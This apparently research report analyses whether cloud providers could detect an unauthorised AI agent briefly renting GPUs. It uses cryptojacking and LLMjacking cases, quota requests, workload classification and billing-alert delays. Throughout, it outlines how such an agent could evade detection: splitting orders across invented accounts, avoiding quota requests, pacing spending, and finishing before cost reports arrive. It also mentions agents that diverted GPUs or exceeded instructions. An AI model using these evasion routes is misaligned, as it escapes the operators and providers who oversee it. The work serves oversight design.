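
No one has collected cases of AI agents briefly renting GPUs, so no one knows how often cloud companies would notice such rentals. But the companies have years of experience with people who take over a cloud account, start as many machines as they can and hope to profit before anyone reacts. Many of these people are cryptojackers, who use the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

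In cryptomining, computers repeatedly make and check guesses, and the currency's network rewards whoever finds a winning guess first. Every extra processor adds guesses, and the machines don't need to exchange results while they work. A small miner would rarely win alone, so most join a mining pool, a server that combines the guesses of many machines and shares out the rewards.

Cryptojacking is the closest well-documented precedent for a burst rental by an agent. Both need many processors at short notice, and both favour GPUs. Microsoft calculated in 2023 that an A100 mined one currency about seven times as fast as a T4, and listed those two and the V100 as the GPUs that intruders on Azure abused most. Miners order machines with scripts, much as an agent would. Mining, like running copies of a model, is easy to split among separate machines, so miners can use whatever machines are free in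 any data centre.

The practice continues in 2026. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes miners getting in through AI gateways, the software that passes a company's requests to AI models.

### Amazon's campaign of November 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* follows one campaign closely enough to show where a provider could have noticed it. It began on 2 November 2025 and hit several customers. The intruders had stolen credentials with nearly the powers of an administrator, and in each account they worked through roughly the same steps:

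1. They signed in from an outside hosting company and asked AWS for the account's machine quotas.
2. They sent several trial orders. AWS has a "dry run" option that checks whether a user may start a machine without starting one or charging for it.
3. They created 14 auto scaling groups, which are standing instructions to keep a certain number of machines running. Each group asked for 20 machines and could grow to 999.
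4. When the groups had used up their quota, they started more machines one order at a time to use whatever quota was left.
5. They switched on a setting that stops anyone from deleting a machine until they switch it off again.

The miners were running within ten minutes of the intruders' first access.

The 14 groups were set to start with 280 machines and could have grown to nearly 14,000. Hardly any account has quota for that many, so the high ceiling probably just let the groups grow until they used the account's whole quota. The intruders sought GPUs and other AI chips as spot machines and ordinary processors at the on-demand price, which let them draw on two separate quotas. They also created dozens of container clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack.

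An AI agent with an AWS key could follow the first four steps just as fast, and so could an engineer setting up a large job. A careful engineer would also check the quota and try a dry run first.

GuardDuty, the threat-detection service that Amazon sells to its customers, had several kinds of evidence to work with:

- somebody was using the credentials from an unusual network and location;
- the commands were unusual for that account;
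- the machines were contacting addresses that belong to mining pools;
- a mining program was running on them, which GuardDuty can see if the customer has turned on monitoring inside the machines.

The service combined evidence of this kind into one critical-severity alert that an intruder had taken over a group of machines. Combining it matters because the first two signs have possible innocent explanations, such as an employee travelling or working on a new project.

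Amazon's engineers realised the attacks were part of one campaign because they saw similar techniques in many customers' accounts. If an agent places only one order in one account, they have no related activity to compare it with.

AWS was describing its own product, and it doesn't report the time between the first machine and the first alert or how many machines ran. The case is therefore good evidence that a provider can recognise a sudden fleet of miners, but much weaker evidence that the provider, or the customer who receives the alert, would shut the fleet down within a day.

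### Two campaigns on Azure

In 2023, Microsoft reported that its investigators had seen cryptojacking run up more than $300,000 in fees. In one attack, the intruder started GPU machines in one Azure region after another, using several accounts, and placed all the orders within three hours. Microsoft argues that miners have to hurry because the theft only pays if the machines start earning quickly, and that this haste nearly always leaves an unusual pattern.

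Three other things stood out in that attack. The user accounts that ordered the machines had never ordered any before, nobody had used GPUs in that environment, and the machines were in regions the customer didn't normally use. In other cases, a user's orders for different machine types suddenly failed one after another because the account had no quota for them, or a user installed GPU drivers on many machines at once.

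All of these signs depend on the account's history. A first GPU order stands out only if the account has gone long enough without one. The signs would therefore work well for an accounting firm whose agent suddenly rents 60 GPU machines, but badly for an AI start-up that orders GPUs every week. They would also be of little use for an account opened yesterday, which has no earlier orders to compare against.

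In the second campaign, which Microsoft's security staff had followed since June 2025, intruders took over poorly protected student and pay-as-you-go accounts and used machines on them to guess passwords and send spam, not to mine cryptocurrency. The case is still helpful because the machines lasted about as long as a burst rental would. Pranavahebbar reports that the intruders deleted some after only three or four hours and others after a day or two.

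One computer controlled by the intruders started 154 machines this way. It had access to 36 Azure subscriptions, so it averaged about four machines in each. Someone looking at one subscription would have seen a small order, and only Microsoft could see all 36.

The campaign set off more than 800,000 alerts, which hid the important ones. Staff often dismissed alerts about the password guessing because the traffic came from Azure's own addresses and looked harmless. Traffic from an agent on a rented cloud machine would look harmless for the same reason.

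Pranavahebbar also compares two groups of machines. The intruders created one through a hijacked user account, and it was gone within three hours. They created the other through a guest account they had added themselves, and it lasted a full day. The post doesn't say who deleted the first group. If Microsoft or the customer did, three hours is an encouraging response time. An agent that rented 152 H100s for a day but lost them after three hours would get an eighth of its computing, worth about $1,250. If the intruders deleted the machines themselves, we learn only that a renter may need them for just a few hours.

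### Quota requests as an early warning

Nearly all the signs described so far appear after the machines have started, but a request for more quota comes earlier. Microsoft's investigators treat such a request as one of the first things to look for when they suspect this kind of theft, and they have seen intruders raise quotas up to a month before using them.

The intruders in the 2025 campaign filed support tickets asking for 960 cores of one machine type in several regions. Those were ordinary processors, but Azure's eight-H100 server has 96 cores, so the same number of cores on GPU machines would have covered ten servers, or 80 GPUs. To find such cases, Pranavahebbar suggests listing the users with high-risk sign-ins and checking whether any of them asked for quota within the next two hours.

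The same sign appeared in a theft where the intruder wanted AI capacity. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an intruder used a leaked access token to enter a company's cloud, started containers that ran AI agent software, and requested more quota for high-performance hardware. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* adds that the intruder had already started some high-performance machines and wanted more GPUs. Lojo notes that firms that manage cloud accounts for other companies may see such a request before their clients do, and advises these firms to review requests that software files automatically.

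A quota request is useful to the provider mainly because the provider can refuse it. Microsoft says that requesting more quota is risky for an intruder because Azure reviews the increases and some need a support ticket. Intruders who lacked permission to request an increase used the quota the account already had. An agent with a new hyperscaler account would normally have to request more, and the provider could question the request before any GPU started.

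An agent can avoid requesting more quota by using a company's spare quota or a neocloud with looser limits. The request is also an ambiguous warning, because every legitimate customer who outgrows a default limit files one, and a start-up's request for its first 80 GPUs looks much the same as an agent's.

### A customer who lied about his business

Charles O. Parks III is a better model for an agent with no operator than the intruders in these campaigns, because he opened his own accounts instead of using other people's.

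Between January and August 2021, Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud companies and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He registered many accounts under different names, companies and email addresses. He told one provider that he was building an online training company that would teach 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. These details come from *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

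Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and the court postponed setting the amount of restitution.

The computing averaged about $14,000 a day over those eight months, more than the entire budget of the agent with $10,000. The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions. He also persuaded them to give him higher service levels and, according to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), the same office's announcement of the charges, to let him pay later.

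The detection worked to some extent, but the follow-up failed, which suggests that emailing the customer may not settle a provider's doubts about an unusual order. A language model can write a convincing description of a training company in seconds and answer further emails just as easily. A provider would learn more by asking for something an agent can't easily produce, such as a video call with the owner or a deposit from a company bank account.

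The case is five years old, and providers may have tightened their procedures since. Parks also needed months of computing to earn his million, which gave providers many chances to cut him off, but they would have very few with an agent that needs only one day.

Other miners abuse free trials, opening one account after another and using up the free credit in each. Microsoft considers this easier for a provider to detect than mining in a hijacked account, where the intruder can pass orders off as the legitimate user's. An agent that opens its own accounts would likewise be easier to detect, at least until it had built up some history.

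### Looking inside the machine

Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection can catch cryptominers regardless of who rented the machine. It scans the memory of a running virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Malicious software inside the machine therefore has little chance of switching the scanner off, and the machine keeps running during the scan.

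The scanner checks data such as the names of running programs, how much of the processor each one uses, and fingerprints of blocks of memory. It compares these with signatures of known mining software. It also searches for patterns that miners need, such as the constants used in proof-of-work calculations. It scans each machine at startup and every 30 minutes after that. A miner that started just after one scan could therefore run for half an hour before the next, which is about 2% of a one-day job.

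That is easily fast enough to stop a burst. Google had a strong reason to build the tool. When the company introduced it, Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* noted that intruders had mined cryptocurrency on 86% of the hijacked machines in one of Google's early threat reports.

The scanner would be of little use against an agent, though, because it can only find software it has signatures for. A provider could write signatures for the popular programs that run open-weight models, but they would match the machines of thousands of ordinary customers. Mining software on a company's server is nearly always a sign of trouble, but most people who rent a GPU do so to run a language model.

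Google turns the tool on automatically for customers with its premium security package and shows them the results, but they can turn it off. An agent with its own account would therefore decide whether its machines are scanned, and would receive the warnings about itself. Google can't scan Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory to keep even the provider out, and it doesn't scan machines with Arm processors.

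### Signals that carry over to an agent

The table sorts the signals from these cases by whether they would also appear if an unauthorised agent rented GPUs. The verdicts are inferences from how each signal works.

| Signal | Agent on its operator's account | Agent with its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in the number of machines | Yes, if the operator's normal use is small or steady | Yes, but there is no earlier use to compare it with |
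| First use of GPUs | Yes, except at AI companies | Always true of a new account, so uninformative |
| Large order from a new account | No | Yes |
| Quota checks, failed orders and requests for more | Only if the spare quota runs out | Yes at hyperscalers, less often at neoclouds |
| Orders in many regions | Only if the job can run on scattered machines | Only if the job can run on scattered machines |
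| Sign-in from an unusual place | Usually not, because the agent already has access | No usual place to compare it with |
| Unpaid bill or complaint from a victim | Probably, once the operator sees the charge | Not if the agent pays in advance with its own money |
| Contact with mining pools | No | No |
| Known mining software | No | No |

The last two rows list the most reliable evidence that a machine is mining, and neither signal appears when an agent uses the machine for something else. ROME, the Alibaba agent that diverted GPUs during training, was detected partly because its traffic resembled mining. If it had used those GPUs to run a second copy of itself, there would have been no such traffic. The remaining signals are the size and timing of an order, which ordinary customers also change without warning when they have a deadline.

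Whether an agent orders machines in many regions also depends on the job. An agent running separate copies of a model might collect spare machines around the world, as the Azure miner did, while one training a model would order all its machines in a single region.

An intrusion on 28 November 2025 gives a rough test of this sorting, because the intruder was apparently after AI computing. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes how someone entered a company's AWS account with leaked credentials and became an administrator in eight minutes. The intruder then tried five times to start a large GPU server, but failed each time because Amazon had none free. The capacity error suggests that the account already had enough quota for the server. The intruder instead started an older server with eight A100s at $32.77 an hour and shut it down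 after five minutes, for unclear reasons. The GPU time cost less than $3.

A setup script in the victim's storage would have installed common training software and started training a model. It would also have left the server open to anyone on the internet, so the intruder may have planned to resell access. A language model probably wrote part of the script, since the script tried to download code from an Anthropic repository that doesn't exist. The intruder also tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012.

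A search for mining software would have found nothing on that server. Brucato and Clark, of the cloud security company Sysdig, list rules for detecting the attack that mostly cover stolen permissions and misuse of hosted models. None detects when someone starts a GPU machine, though one would detect when someone opens a server to the whole internet. An agent using its own account would not need to steal permissions, so most of those rules would have nothing to detect.

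Repeated failed orders are a more promising signal. Five failed orders for the same scarce server in quick succession, followed by an order for a lesser one, suggest that somebody wants GPUs urgently and isn't particular about which. Providers record every failed order. But customers with deadlines behave the same way when machines are scarce, and some run scripts that keep trying all night.

### When the renter pays the bill

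Cloud miners steal computing because mining in the cloud loses money for anyone who pays for it. Microsoft calls it "not financially viable if one is paying for the compute used". Parks, for example, got less than 29 cents of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing he used, though the ratio changes with the price of the coins.

Miners are detectable largely because they use stolen accounts. The thief has to get in from outside, which produces an unusual sign-in, and the victim sees a strange charge and complains. Because so few people would pay to mine in the cloud, a provider that finds a miner can also be fairly confident that something is wrong before it knows anything about the customer. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that hijacked identities were behind 83% of compromises, so most of providers' experience is with accounts whose rightful owner wants the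 intruder gone.

An agent may have good reason to pay for a rental. Running a few hundred copies of an open-weight model for a day can be worth $10,000 to it even if the work earns no money. It can pay with money it has earned, or with a card its operator gave it for something else. Once the payment clears, the seller has made a good sale, and investigating may annoy a customer who would otherwise come back. The seller therefore has less reason to investigate than the two providers Parks left with unpaid bills, and even they took months to stop him.

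An agent that pays for its computing also has no need to hurry. Miners order everything in three hours because they expect to be cut off, and the rush is a large part of the unusual pattern Microsoft looks for. An agent whose account is in good standing could spread the same GPU-hours over a week, and the mining cases would then overstate how easy the agent is to detect.

The cryptomining analogy fits better when an agent exceeds its instructions on a company's account. The company is then a victim much like the owner of a hijacked account, with the same reasons to check the bill and object. The DN42 agent's operator did so after about a day. The owner of a stolen card will also eventually dispute the charge, though this may happen weeks after a one-day rental has ended. The analogy is weakest for an agent that has its own money and no operator, the case that worries people most.

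These cases show which signals have worked at least once, but not how often providers catch a burst, even when the computing is stolen. Amazon and Microsoft wrote about intrusions they had found. Their posts would not include a miner who stayed below the alert levels or whose victim never read the bill.

### Stolen access to AI models

Since 2024, thieves have also targeted hosted AI models in the same accounts. They steal the credentials a company uses to access a model and run up charges on its account, which security companies call LLMjacking. This isn't a rental of computing power, but the thieves want AI work done rather than coins mined, so their usage is closer to what an agent would produce.

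Charges from stolen access to AI models can rise faster than those from cryptomining. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Google's investigators handled. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anybody cut off access. Google contrasts this with the "gradual" costs of cryptojacking.

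This is consistent with miners running within ten minutes, because each machine adds only a limited amount to the bill per hour and the quota limits the number of machines. At the price of the server that Brucato and Clark's intruder started, a thief would need about 127 servers, with more than 1,000 GPUs in all, to run up $100,000 in a day. A thief with a model key doesn't need any machines. Shivam (2026) describes a case from CrowdStrike, a security company, in which nearly 200,000 requests went through in two minutes, or about 1,600 a second.

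METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had a theft that shows how such a burst can hide. In March 2026, an attacker found an app that one of its researchers had put online with a faulty login, and got the key to a model account out of it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, an average of nearly $29,000 a day. METR (2026) gives three reasons for not noticing sooner:

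- its researchers often run very large tests, so heavy use and strange error messages were normal;
- its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the model company had turned away for exceeding a limit;
- the model company had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

A large AI company whose agent rented extra GPUs could easily be in the same position. Its normal use would be high and uneven, it might be drawing on prepaid or donated cloud credits, and nobody would receive a surprising invoice. METR's experience suggests that $10,000 of extra computing could go unnoticed in such an account for weeks. At a small company with a steady bill, anyone who checked the account would notice the same amount.

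Stolen access may also make renting unnecessary. An agent that can use someone else's account at a leading AI company gets a better model than any it could download, though the company can read its requests and refuse them. Some capacity doesn't require a stolen key. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker directing an automated hacking tool with model servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Researchers had counted about 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. In a later AI-assisted campaign, which took more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days, the victims paid for most of the operation (Fadilpašić, 2026, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*). None of this activity would appear in a cloud company's records as a new customer renting GPUs.

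METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can and set up monitoring for unusual use. It has also tried to remove alerts that were mostly noise, because its staff had grown so used to spurious errors that a real theft looked like another one.

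## What billing and usage records show, and how soon

A provider's billing and usage records could reveal a burst rental of 152 H100s even if the customer pays in full and does not mine cryptocurrency. Some of these records exist within minutes of an order, but others appear only about a day later, when a one-day burst is over.

### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues drew on privacy policies and conversations with providers to sort the data that providers could use into five layers. The table applies these layers to the one-day order for 152 H100s.

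| Layer | Examples | What it would reveal | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, card, IP address, device | Who claims to be renting | Easily, for much of it |
| Billing records | Type of machine, hours used | 19 eight-GPU servers for 24 hours | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the servers are working together | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it |
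| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Whether the chips are working, and hints about the type of job | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | What the job does | Providers don't normally see it |

Billing records are hard to fake because the provider creates them. But each record belongs to an account, and the provider knows who owns the account only from the customer details. If an agent spreads 19 servers over ten accounts under ten invented names, the billing records are all accurate, but none shows a large burst. To link the accounts, the provider would have to compare cards, IP addresses and devices, which are much easier to falsify than billing records.

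Providers use cluster data to keep their data centres running. Six providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often collect data on clusters and individual machines and use it to understand customers' workloads, though only some providers appear to collect machine data.

A customer can distort both kinds of data by running the job in an unusual way, such as leaving chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues suggest that the lost efficiency may deter a company whose training run costs tens of millions of dollars. It is less likely to deter an agent with a small job. Halving its speed to look harmless would raise the agent's bill from $10,000 to $20,000, or from about $530 to $1,050 if the job needs only one server for a day at full speed.

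Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data except when they need to keep the service running or the law compels them. Confidential computing might one day let them verify facts about a job without looking at its code or data. The H100 chip has a mode that prevents the provider from seeing inside a job, and a customer could use it to prove one fact, such as which data the job used, without revealing anything else. Engineers have yet to show that such proofs work in ordinary commercial use, and an agent with something to hide wouldn't provide one voluntarily.

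### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used or could have used. A provider can do it roughly from billing records:

operations = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job actually achieves. For 152 H100s over 24 hours, at the 40% typical of a well-run training job, the total is

152 × (989 × 10¹²) × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10²¹ operations.

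The provider knows everything in this formula except the utilisation. If it assumes 100%, it gets a ceiling of 1.3 × 10²², about an eighth of the EU's lowest threshold. H100s run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so a cautious provider might double the ceiling, to about a quarter of the threshold. The provider can therefore use billing records alone to rule out that this rental trained a model from scratch that reaches the threshold.

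Providers can also measure the work instead of assuming it. Heim and colleagues list several ways to do this, including reading counters on the chips and tracking memory traffic or power use. Power is a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so they are poorly protected against tampering by customers.

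A more serious problem is that the number of operations is a poor guide to the danger of running copies of a finished model. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. Suppose 300 copies of Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, each write 50 tokens a second for a day. Their output takes

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 300 × 50 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is less than a sixtieth of the training job's total on a fleet of similar cost. Reading long inputs would add many operations, but the gap would probably remain large, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A provider that looked only at measured operations might conclude that the customer was hardly using its GPUs, so the number of machines on the bill would be a better warning.

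### Total and rate

The same amount of computing can look very different depending on whether the provider tracks total operations or operations per second. Each rental in the table costs about $10,000 at the October price.

| Rental | Total at 40% utilisation | Peak rate (operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 H100s for 30 days | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 22 H100s for 7 days | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
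| 152 H100s for 1 day | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Doing a month's work in a day multiplies the rate of computation by thirty but leaves the total almost unchanged. A limit of 10²³ total operations would miss all three rentals, since even the 152 H100s would need 19 days to reach it. A rate limit of 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s, would catch the one-day burst as soon as the machines started but would miss the other two rentals.

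Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track both a customer's total computing use and its rate of use. Their reason concerns much larger customers, such as a company that trains a model partly at one provider and then moves it to another, staying below the limit on total use at each. Either provider could still infer the size of the project from the rate.

President Biden's 2023 order included a threshold for computing rate as well as one for total computation. According to Ansari, it required providers to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, about 665 times the size of the one-day burst. The rate threshold would have to be hundreds of times lower to catch the burst, and it would then catch many ordinary customers too.

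### Guessing the type of job

Providers may also want to know what type of job a customer is running, and inferring this from outside is called workload classification. Training a model usually keeps many chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. A server that runs a finished model for users has a less even load because requests arrive irregularly.

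The best-known test used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains machine-level measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model. Other studies of high-performance computing reached nearly the same accuracy, some using only power draw.

These results are encouraging, but Heim and colleagues give three reasons why they may not hold in a commercial data centre:

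- the researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than customers' would be;
- they used only a few hardware configurations and sizes of job;
- an error rate of 5% may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

At that error rate, a provider that classified 10,000 jobs would get about 500 wrong. Researchers could test the first two problems on usage data that Google and Alibaba have published from their clusters.

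These studies also didn't test whether classifiers still work when a customer deliberately disguises a job. In the April 2026 review of hardware-level controls, Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Ansari rates classification as ready to use when customers cooperate, but as needing more engineering when they don't. Accuracy also falls when a customer splits a training run across providers. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use alone, and notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar.

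An agent running an open-weight model might not need to hide its workload, since so many ordinary customers run such models too. Classifying the workload would tell the provider more if the agent had declared a different purpose. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their purpose and checking the declaration against the measurements. The provider would have reason to contact a customer who claimed to be rendering a film while its machines behaved like a model server. But Heim and colleagues propose this only for customers with hardware suited to frontier training, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of chips. Under that threshold, the provider would never ask the renter of 152 H100s for a declaration.

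### Three clocks

**Launch logs** record the commands that start machines. AWS's log, CloudTrail, shows a command within minutes, according to InfoQ, and a customer can set an alert for commands that start large machines. The provider can act sooner, because it has to process the command before the machine starts.

**Usage measurements** show what running machines are doing. How soon these measurements arrive depends on how often someone collects and checks them. DoiT, which sells cloud-cost software, checks real-time usage data every 30 minutes.

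**Cost reports** are the slowest to arrive because the provider must match usage with prices, discounts and credits before it can tell the customer what a machine cost. The table gives the delays each hyperscaler publishes for its customers.

| Provider | Cost data appears | Budget alerts | Alerts for unusual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Within 24 hours | Updated up to three times a day | Up to 24 hours after the usage |
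| Azure | Usually in 8 to 24 hours | Checked every 24 hours, with an email about an hour later | 36 hours after the day ends |
| Google Cloud | Usually within a day, sometimes later | Sent when spending passes a threshold, after a delay | Earlier than cost data, but only for four services |

Based on the figures in Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets, Azure's delays can add up to 49 hours between the usage and the email alerting the customer. A cost might take 24 hours to appear, just miss that day's budget check, and wait another 24 hours for the next one. The email would then add an hour. In the best case, it would arrive about nine hours after the usage.

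Azure's alerts for unusual spending can be slower still. According to the China cloud edition of Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*, the check runs 36 hours after the end of the day (UTC), so that the data is complete. If an agent started its machines just after midnight UTC, the check would run about 60 hours later.

AWS (2025) announced a faster method that November. It compares the latest 24 hours with the same hours on earlier days, whereas the old method compared an unfinished calendar day with complete ones. Detection is still delayed until cost data arrives, and AWS runs the check only about three times a day.

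New accounts get the least protection from these alerts. AWS needs ten days of history before it can detect unusual spending on a service the customer has just started using. This would include a company's first GPU rental if AWS had no earlier record of the company using that service. Azure compares each day with the previous 60 days. Its cost tools may also take up to 48 hours to become fully available for a new subscription, so a one-day burst could end before the owner could create a budget. The alerts go only to people the account holder has chosen, so they don't help if the agent holds the account.

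Customers face these delays, but providers may know sooner. Heim and colleagues point out that no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and bills usage, but each must have accurate internal systems for doing so. Some already share faster figures. Huawei Cloud promises hourly updates to budgets and alerts in *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024). Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, describes limits on some of Google's AI services that take effect within minutes because Google uses estimated costs instead of waiting for the final ones. The one-day delay therefore reflects how companies prepare bills, and a provider looking for bursts wouldn't have to wait that long.

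### What happens when a budget runs out

A budget alert normally only notifies the customer. Microsoft states that Azure's budgets don't affect a customer's machines or stop their use. A customer can connect an alert to software that shuts machines down, but has to set this up in advance.

AWS lets a customer attach an action to a budget, such as stopping machines or blocking new ones. But AWS warns that if the machines belong to an auto scaling group, it will replace any that the action stops, unless another action removes the group's permission to start new ones. The miners in Amazon's 2025 case used 14 such groups, and an engineer's agent might well use one for ordinary reasons.

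Google budgets have a similar weakness. Google can send budget updates to a customer's software several times a day, but more charges may arrive after that software has shut everything down, according to a Google warning quoted in a reply in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*.

AWS and Google both introduced firmer spending limits in 2026. Google's spend caps, which pause a service when its spending reaches a set monthly amount, became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They cover only four services: the Gemini API, Google's agent platform and two products for running web applications. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* doesn't list Compute Engine, where customers rent GPU machines, among them, and the caps don't pause machines that are already running. A spend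 cap could stop an agent that was making too many Gemini requests, but not one that had rented 19 GPU servers.

AWS's new spend limit is more relevant because it stops rented machines. When a project reaches its monthly limit, AWS pauses everything in the project. Willison (2026) reports in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that AWS launched the feature on 16 September but had so far offered it only to a limited number of customers.

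The limit would have helped the operator of the DN42 agent, who expected to spend very little. It would help a large customer less, because it caps only the month's total. AWS won't accept a limit below its estimate of the customer's likely spending, and a high bill one month raises the minimum for the next. A company that spent $50,000 in October couldn't set a November limit of $5,000, so an agent could spend $10,000 on 1 November without reaching the company's limit. AWS also offers optional early controls, including one that blocks new machines about seven days before the project would reach its limit. But a burst can use up the remaining budget in hours, which leaves AWS little time to predict that the project will reach its limit.

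None of these limits applies unless somebody chooses it. Willison, a software developer, argues that hard limits should be the default and that customers should have to ask for unlimited spending. Businesses may object that a cap could take their website offline, but he expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. A default limit would protect careless operators but would not stop an agent that owns the account, since AWS lets the project owner remove the limit at any time.

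On 1 December, AWS also announced a preview of Greenlight, which keeps agents within rules that a company writes, according to Faisal (2026) in *AWS re:Invent*. A rule checked before each order could block the 60 machines in the earlier example without waiting for cost data, provided all the agent's orders had to go through the check.

### How much of a burst is finished before anyone responds

If a job progresses steadily, the share completed before somebody stops it is

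min(1, (reporting delay + response time) / duration).

The reporting delay runs from the launch until a person or program receives an alert, and the response time runs from the alert until the machines stop. The share of the job completed can't exceed 1.

The table shows this for three lengths of burst. It uses illustrative times of 10 minutes for a launch alert, 30 minutes for a usage alert, and two hours for a person on call to investigate and act. The cost delays are the longest published for AWS and for an Azure budget.

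| Record and response | 6-hour burst | 24-hour burst | 7-day burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch log, automatic stop | 3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Launch log, person on call | 36% | 9% | 1.3% |
| Usage measurements, person on call | 42% | 10% | 1.5% |
| AWS cost data, person on call | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Azure budget email, person on call | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Launch log, nobody looks for 60 hours | 100% | 100% | 36% |

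Nobody can stop a one-day burst if usage is reported 24 hours late, however quickly they respond. With a launch log, response time matters far more than the reporting delay. Against a seven-day burst, a day-old cost report that somebody reads promptly is more useful than a Friday evening alert that nobody reads until Monday morning.

Very short jobs can finish before even a fast response. Muennighoff and colleagues' fine-tuning run took 26 minutes. An automatic stop after ten minutes would have interrupted it 38% of the way through, but a person who needed two hours to respond would have acted long after it had finished.

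Cost data is more useful for stopping a slower burst. If a quota limited the same work to eight GPUs, it would take 19 days, and a response based on AWS's cost data would come when the job was only 6% complete.

The harm done before a job is stopped depends on the type of work as well as how much of it is finished. An agent searching software for flaws may find a serious one in the first hour and keep it after the machines stop. An agent factoring a large number has nothing usable until the final stage. A training job falls in between, since the agent can copy out a partly trained model if it has saved its progress. Stopping a burst at 9% saves most of the money in every case, but it doesn't always prevent the agent from gaining the capability.

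### Prevention, interruption and investigation

Only information available before the machines start can prevent a burst. This includes the customer's sign-up details and the order itself, which can be checked against a quota or a rule about which machines the account may rent. AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive machine types in accounts that don't need them. A company could put its agents in such an account and require a person to lift the block. Unusually large orders could also require confirmation from the account's owner before the machines start.

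Launch logs and usage measurements can support an interruption. Launch logs are the better trigger because they arrive first and customers can't easily alter them. Usage measurements help the person on call decide whether the alert matters, for example by showing whether 19 new servers are exchanging data constantly or not communicating at all. Providers can already cut off an account, but cutting off a legitimate customer is damaging. Heim and colleagues also describe milder steps, such as slowing access, much as a bank temporarily flags a transaction for review. A provider might take a mild step after ten minutes, on evidence too weak to justify closing the account.

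Cost reports can reveal a rental that lasts a week or more in time for someone to stop it. For a one-day burst, they are useful only in a later investigation. Together with the launch logs, they would show which account rented the machines, when, and how many, but not what the agent made. Providers also meter the data that leaves their networks. A transfer of 600 gigabytes shortly before the machines shut down would suggest that somebody had copied out a large model, but a list of software flaws would fit in a file too small to notice.

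## Telling an unauthorised agent from an ordinary customer

An early alert helps only if the provider can tell an unauthorised agent from a customer in a hurry. Many honest customers rent GPUs suddenly and return them soon afterwards, and they increasingly use software to place their orders.

### What ordinary GPU use looks like

Cloud companies rarely publish what their customers rent, but several organisations have published records of the jobs on their own GPU clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares six months of jobs at Shanghai AI Laboratory with older records from Microsoft, Alibaba and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. At all four, most jobs used a single GPU and fewer than 7% used more than eight. The median job at the Shanghai laboratory lasted two minutes, partly because developers constantly run small tests on unfinished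 models.

A few large jobs use most of a cluster's GPU time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in 4 million jobs at Meta, and *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports it on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s that a single project used to develop a medical language model.

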